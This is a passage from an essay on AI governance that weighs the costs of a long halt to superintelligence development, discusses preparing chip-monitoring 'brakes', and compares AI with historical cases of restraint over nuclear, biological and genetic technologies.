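A long halt is much easier to justify for somebody who cares only about the survival of civilisation. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for other disasters, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk and waiting thirty adds about three. Either wait is worthwhile if it removes a 10% chance of extinction. So a halt lasting decades is hard to justify by the interests of present people alone, unless the danger is well above 10%, but quite easy to justify by the interests of future generations.

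There are also factual disagreements, because Bostrom's calculation assumes that superintelligence would end death from disease and old age almost at once, and that nothing else would save lives in the meantime. The treaty would leave existing models in use and permit specialised AI for medicine. If those tools can do much of what people hope for from superintelligence, people would lose less by waiting. Carlsmith also doubts that people value a greatly extended life as much as the calculation implies, because hardly anyone lives as though their main aim were to survive until superintelligence arrives.

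### Building the brakes

Carlsmith separates the decision to stop from the ability to stop. He thinks the case for "building the brakes" is quite strong, even though he is unsure how much anyone should use them. Even if no one expects to need the brakes, it would be foolish to discover that they don't work only when they are needed. The work would include locating AI chips, developing ways to monitor them, and agreeing with other countries on what would count as a violation.

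Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that can withstand tampering by a capable government. Until those exist, inspectors have to be on site or someone has to switch the chips off. If governments wait for clear proof of danger before they start work, they may have no reliable way to act on it when it comes.

People who reject the treaty have reason to support some of this preparation. It doesn't require giving up medical advances or a lead in AI, and it could help them if they later change their minds about the danger. But a government that can locate and turn off every large group of chips gains power even if it never declares a halt. People who mainly fear the enforcers will want limits on that power from the start.

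Scher and colleagues object that AI development should stop well before the danger point, because nobody can reliably say where that point is. Carlsmith would keep weighing the costs of stopping as evidence comes in, and accepts that they might sometimes justify going ahead despite a significant risk. He also disagrees with those who would give up on making AI safe and work only for a ban, because he expects any halt to be temporary and wants safety researchers to have made progress by the time it ends. He thinks even a few years would help, since the first years of extra safety research are likely to be the most productive.

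## What decides whether a dangerous technology is forgone

Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, governments would give up something many people expect to be enormously valuable. The best evidence on whether they might do so is how people have treated other dangerous technologies. The table compares those cases with AI. Where an actor had no rival, the gain is whatever it got by continuing with the technology.

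| Case and outcome | Did people believe in the danger? | What would a defector gain? | How many could defect? | Could others see a violation? | Was there a scarce input to control? | Was there a substitute? | Could anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission secrecy, 1939** (failed) | Some did | Credit and funding | Several laboratories | Yes, on publication | No | Private circulation of papers | No |
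| **Atomic bomb with no German rival, 1944–45** (went ahead) | Yes | Victory and postwar power | One country | No | Uranium and huge plants | Conventional bombing | No |
| **International control, 1946** (failed) | Yes | A bomb that others lacked | Two countries at first | Only with inspectors | Uranium | None | Partly |
| **Hydrogen bomb, 1950** (went ahead) | Yes | A far bigger bomb | Two countries | Yes, in tests | Tritium, in early designs | Large atomic bombs | Partly |
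| **Biological weapons, United States, 1969** (stopped) | Yes | Little | Most industrial countries | Rarely | No | Nuclear weapons | Not an epidemic |
| **Biological weapons, Soviet Union, from 1972** (cheated) | Yes | A secret weapon and money for biology | Most industrial countries | Rarely | No | Nuclear weapons | Not an epidemic |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** (held for seven months) | As a possibility | Credit | A few laboratories | Yes, on publication | Skills, at first | Other experiments | Perhaps not |
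| **Gene-edited babies** (mostly held) | Mostly | Fame, later a large market | Many laboratories | Often only after a birth | Hardly | Embryo screening, usually | Not for the child |
| **Mirror bacteria** (held so far) | Mostly | Glory and perhaps some drugs | Nobody yet | Perhaps, but too late | Long-term funding | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Probably not |
| **AI, 2026** (going ahead) | Disputed | Profit, perhaps dominance | A few companies in two countries | Large data centres yes, research no | Advanced chips | Weaker or specialised AI, for some uses | Not after losing control |

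### Which columns matter most

The two superpowers' decisions about biological weapons make the most useful comparison because their circumstances were so similar. Both joined the treaty, both had nuclear arsenals that made biological weapons largely redundant, and neither could see inside the other's laboratories. They differed mainly in what they thought they had to gain. American planners saw little military use for the weapons, while Soviet generals saw more and Soviet biologists wanted the funding.

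Fission research in 1939 and recombinant DNA research in 1974 are another pair of similar cases, but only the biologists held back as a group. In both cases, only a few laboratories could do the work, and researchers competed for credit, which anyone who broke an agreement could claim only by making the work public. But the biologists best placed to go ahead had signed the letter asking everyone to wait, while Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and Joliot wanted to publish. The biologists also had to wait only seven months, and no war was coming.

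The gain a defector expects seems to best distinguish the technologies that were forgone from those that weren't, followed by whether the people in the lead take the warning seriously. Belief in the danger isn't enough by itself to produce restraint. Truman's advisers knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb would be, and that made them more afraid of a Soviet one.

The substitute and gain columns overlap, since a good substitute leaves less to gain. A substitute matters only if the people who decide accept it. Oppenheimer's committee thought large atomic bombs were an adequate substitute for the hydrogen bomb, but the officials who advised Truman didn't.

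The factors in the other columns explain less about why restraint succeeded or failed. In 1944 the United States was the only country close to a bomb and still carried on, whereas dozens of countries could have made biological weapons and most apparently didn't. Mistakes would have been hard to undo in nearly every case, so irreversibility can't explain the different outcomes. Visibility and scarce inputs may matter more for whether restraint lasts. In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, and inspectors still keep track of uranium.

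This evidence is weak. Seven yes-or-no questions have 128 possible sets of answers, and the table has only nine historical cases, several of which involve the same people or the same rivalry. Anyone filling it in also knows how each case ended, and may assume that a country that gave up a weapon can't have wanted it much. The American entry for 1969 is among the most reliable, because officials wrote down their low opinion of the weapons before Nixon decided.

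The most important factor is how much a government stands to gain, and this is hard to judge for AI. A government that expects to control superintelligence has more to gain from it than Truman had from the hydrogen bomb, while one that expects to lose control has about as little to gain as it would from mirror bacteria. Having few competitors makes restraint somewhat easier, and *On Inevitability* argues that only the United States and China are really in the race. But rivalry with the Soviet Union alone was enough to lead Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

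### The view that whatever can be built will be

People who think restraint is hopeless often rely on a general claim about technology. Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable* describes the usual version, which is that AGI is too useful not to build. Spengler made a broader claim, that Western culture couldn't stop inventing.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills up. Similarly, a technology that nobody is working on becomes easier to develop as knowledge and instruments improve elsewhere,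 until even a tiny effort is enough.

The condition concerns research in general. If the conjecture is true, banning only superintelligence would eventually fail, because other research would keep making superintelligence easier to build. But Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed. A permanent ban aims at the second outcome, so nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail without already assuming that it will.

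The conjecture also gives no dates. It is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so if specialised tools could cure most diseases, humanity would have that capability without superintelligence. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. Much of their evidence is that inventors working separately often arrive at the same thing. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham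 Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for the telephone on the same day.

These examples show that one inventor's refusal would have made little difference. They are much weaker evidence about a rule that binds every inventor, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. The sample is also biased, because it excludes any technology that everybody gave up before it was invented.

Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim to account for apparent exceptions. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas did the same job, but nothing could match nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming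 economic or military advantage.

The narrower claim fits the table fairly well, but Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that no evidence could count against it. If everybody gave up a technology, the claim's defenders could always decide that the advantage wasn't overwhelming. One way round this is to use only judgements that people made before they knew the outcome. The United States built the hydrogen bomb after supporters called it vital in 1949, and gave up biological weapons after officials called them nearly useless in 1969. Both cases fit the claim, but two decisions by one country are weak evidence for a general rule.

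Drago's counterexamples are mixed. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they could have used handcarts, so a useful invention can go unused for centuries. Drago also points out that governments supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. This shows that people can speed up a technology's development, which is easier than giving a technology up.

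Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) treats relentless innovation, inevitable proliferation and "deployment without reversal" as conjectures that have survived scrutiny, not as laws. Chlorofluorocarbons are a counterexample to the last of these. Factories put them into refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, but governments phased them out after scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. A few large companies made most of these gases and could sell substitutes.

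For AI, the narrower claim depends on whether the builder can control what it builds. Barnett and colleagues base their argument on the growth that AI would bring to any country that adopted it. They don't consider that a country could lose control of its AI, which would take the advantage away. Someone could therefore accept their whole account of history and still think that a government that believed the warnings about losing control would hold back.

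### The view that restraint is ordinary

Grace doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people think. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks societies have slowed, often drastically, for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, and much of the science of human beings. She thinks complying with ethics and privacy rules may have taken more than half the effort of a harmless survey she ran. Her list also includes cloning and genetically modifying people, which many countries have avoided without any agreement to do so, although she thinks a country that pursued them would become more competitive.

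She adds that minor obstacles can hold up even a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and an early Soviet version of the internet. He also says that countries undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

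Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so more than 70% of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That is a good record if the goal was to limit how many countries have the bomb, but a failure if the goal was to keep every country from having it. The two general views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom's conjecture is about whether anyone ever obtains a capability, while Grace and Maas often count those who held back when others didn't.

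How widespread restraint must be depends on the danger. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts (a research group that Grace co-founded), points out that two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so restraint by half the world removes about half the problem. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by half the world wouldn't be enough.

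### Too few examples, or too many?

Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. A proposal that a committee rejected may survive only in a footnote. Historians who do find it may assume that its backers gave up because it would never have worked.

For illustration, suppose people built 20 dangerous technologies and gave up 30, but historians know about only 10 of the 30. It would look as if people gave up a third of dangerous technologies, when they really gave up 60%. But if half of the 30 were useless, only the other 15 should count as restraint, and the true figure would be 15 out of 35, or 43%.

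Missing records can also make restraint look more common than it is. If defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union had not exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, the ban on such weapons might now look like an almost perfect success. Some governments may be hiding other programmes.

Stories leave out restraint even more than histories do, because there would have been little to tell if Eve had left the fruit alone or Faust had sent the devil away. These two stories can therefore illustrate people's motives, but not how often people fail to restrain themselves.

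The opposite worry is that lists like these contain many technologies that were hardly worth having. Grace wonders whether some of the weapons on her list "just aren't useful". Maas says many of his cases need much more investigation, and some do look doubtful. For example, he credits treaties with ending America's Vietnam War weather-control programmes, but the cloud seeding over Vietnam stopped in 1972 and the treaty against it didn't open for signature until 1977.

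Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that test bans have probably helped to stop nuclear weapons from becoming ever more powerful, since the largest nuclear explosion so far was in 1961.

But a bomb that size would have been a poor use of material. The area a blast flattens grows only as about the two-thirds power of yield, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the first hydrogen device would have flattened about 100 times the area, a tenth of what 1,000 separate bombs would have flattened. The United States also retired its most powerful bombs, though no treaty required it, because accurate missiles could do the job with smaller warheads. The test bans may have helped prevent the giant bomb, but generals had little reason to want it,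 so its absence is weak evidence of how they would treat a weapon they did want.

In 1973 the US government expected nuclear power to supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The high cost of building plants may explain the shortfall, and AI Impacts attributes that cost to safety rules. It argues that the rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and that costs had been falling with experience until about 1970. But utilities were also cancelling orders in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

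Italy and Germany are clearer examples of restraint because they closed working reactors. Building costs can't explain the closures, since the owners had already paid them. Voters and politicians had turned against nuclear power, and restraint was easier because both countries could burn fossil fuels or import electricity instead. The closures may have been a mistake, since AI Impacts estimates that holding back nuclear power has at times caused thousands of deaths a year.

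AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates restraint from lack of interest by looking for cases in which people had a strong incentive to go ahead but stopped because of ethical concerns or harm that wouldn't soon affect them. It has investigated only three, including nuclear power and geoengineering, which here means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.

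The third is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But most of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than Pfizer or Moderna. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt all three cases, because a technology can be worth trillions to the world without giving any particular person or company a strong incentive to pursue it. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create.

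The trials also show how a society can change a decision-maker's incentives. Drug companies need approval for their trials from ethics boards and regulators, who get the blame if a trial goes wrong but little credit if it goes well. This makes these reviewers cautious, sometimes far too cautious. In AI, the company that hopes to sell a model usually also decides whether to build it.

### Delay and abandonment

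Barnett and colleagues concede that a ban can delay a technology, and for AI this may be a large concession. Grace thinks people often treat a temporary delay as worthless. Even the short pause on recombinant DNA gave biologists time to agree on precautions before the work spread to many more laboratories.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues that shares much of their determinism, adds that how an outcome comes about can matter even when the outcome is inevitable. On this view, Britain was always going to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes.

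Evidence for permanent abandonment is much harder to find. Most of the global pauses that AI Impacts has found lasted about 50 years, which is little evidence about whether one could last for 1,000. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000. It would need a yearly risk below 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a few bans that have held since the 1970s aren't enough evidence that any ban's risk is that low.

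Long pauses can also end quickly when circumstances change. Japan restricted guns for about 250 years, a case included in Maas's essay. The country was mostly at peace and cut off from its rivals then, and it never got rid of its guns entirely. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, it began to buy modern ones. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened even faster. The editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

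A delay can also become abandonment without anyone deciding on it. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that might show this. Similarly, when countries stopped building nuclear power stations, engineers stopped learning how to make them cheaper and safer, which gave everyone less reason to build more. AI Impacts isn't sure that the same would happen with AI, because a developer might get close to a dangerous system while releasing very little. A halt meant to be temporary would need to allow safety research, or researchers might never produce the evidence for ending it.

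AI Impacts also argues that stopping an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, since copying is easier than inventing. On this view, governments have a better chance of preventing superintelligence than of getting rid of it later. They also wouldn't need a police state to prevent it. Ordinary regulators and markets were enough to ensure that no American nuclear reactor begun after early 1978 was finished until 2023.

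For a single country, the value of a pause depends on its timing. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, thinks an immediate pause is neither feasible nor quite warranted, and suggests agreeing now on which warning signs should trigger one. In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the United States paused alone too early, it would use up its lead and have less time to be careful when the danger was greatest. Another commenter replies that China might slow down too, because it has been copying American models and would have less to copy. Shulman agrees that China would slow down to some extent but expects the American lead to shrink anyway.
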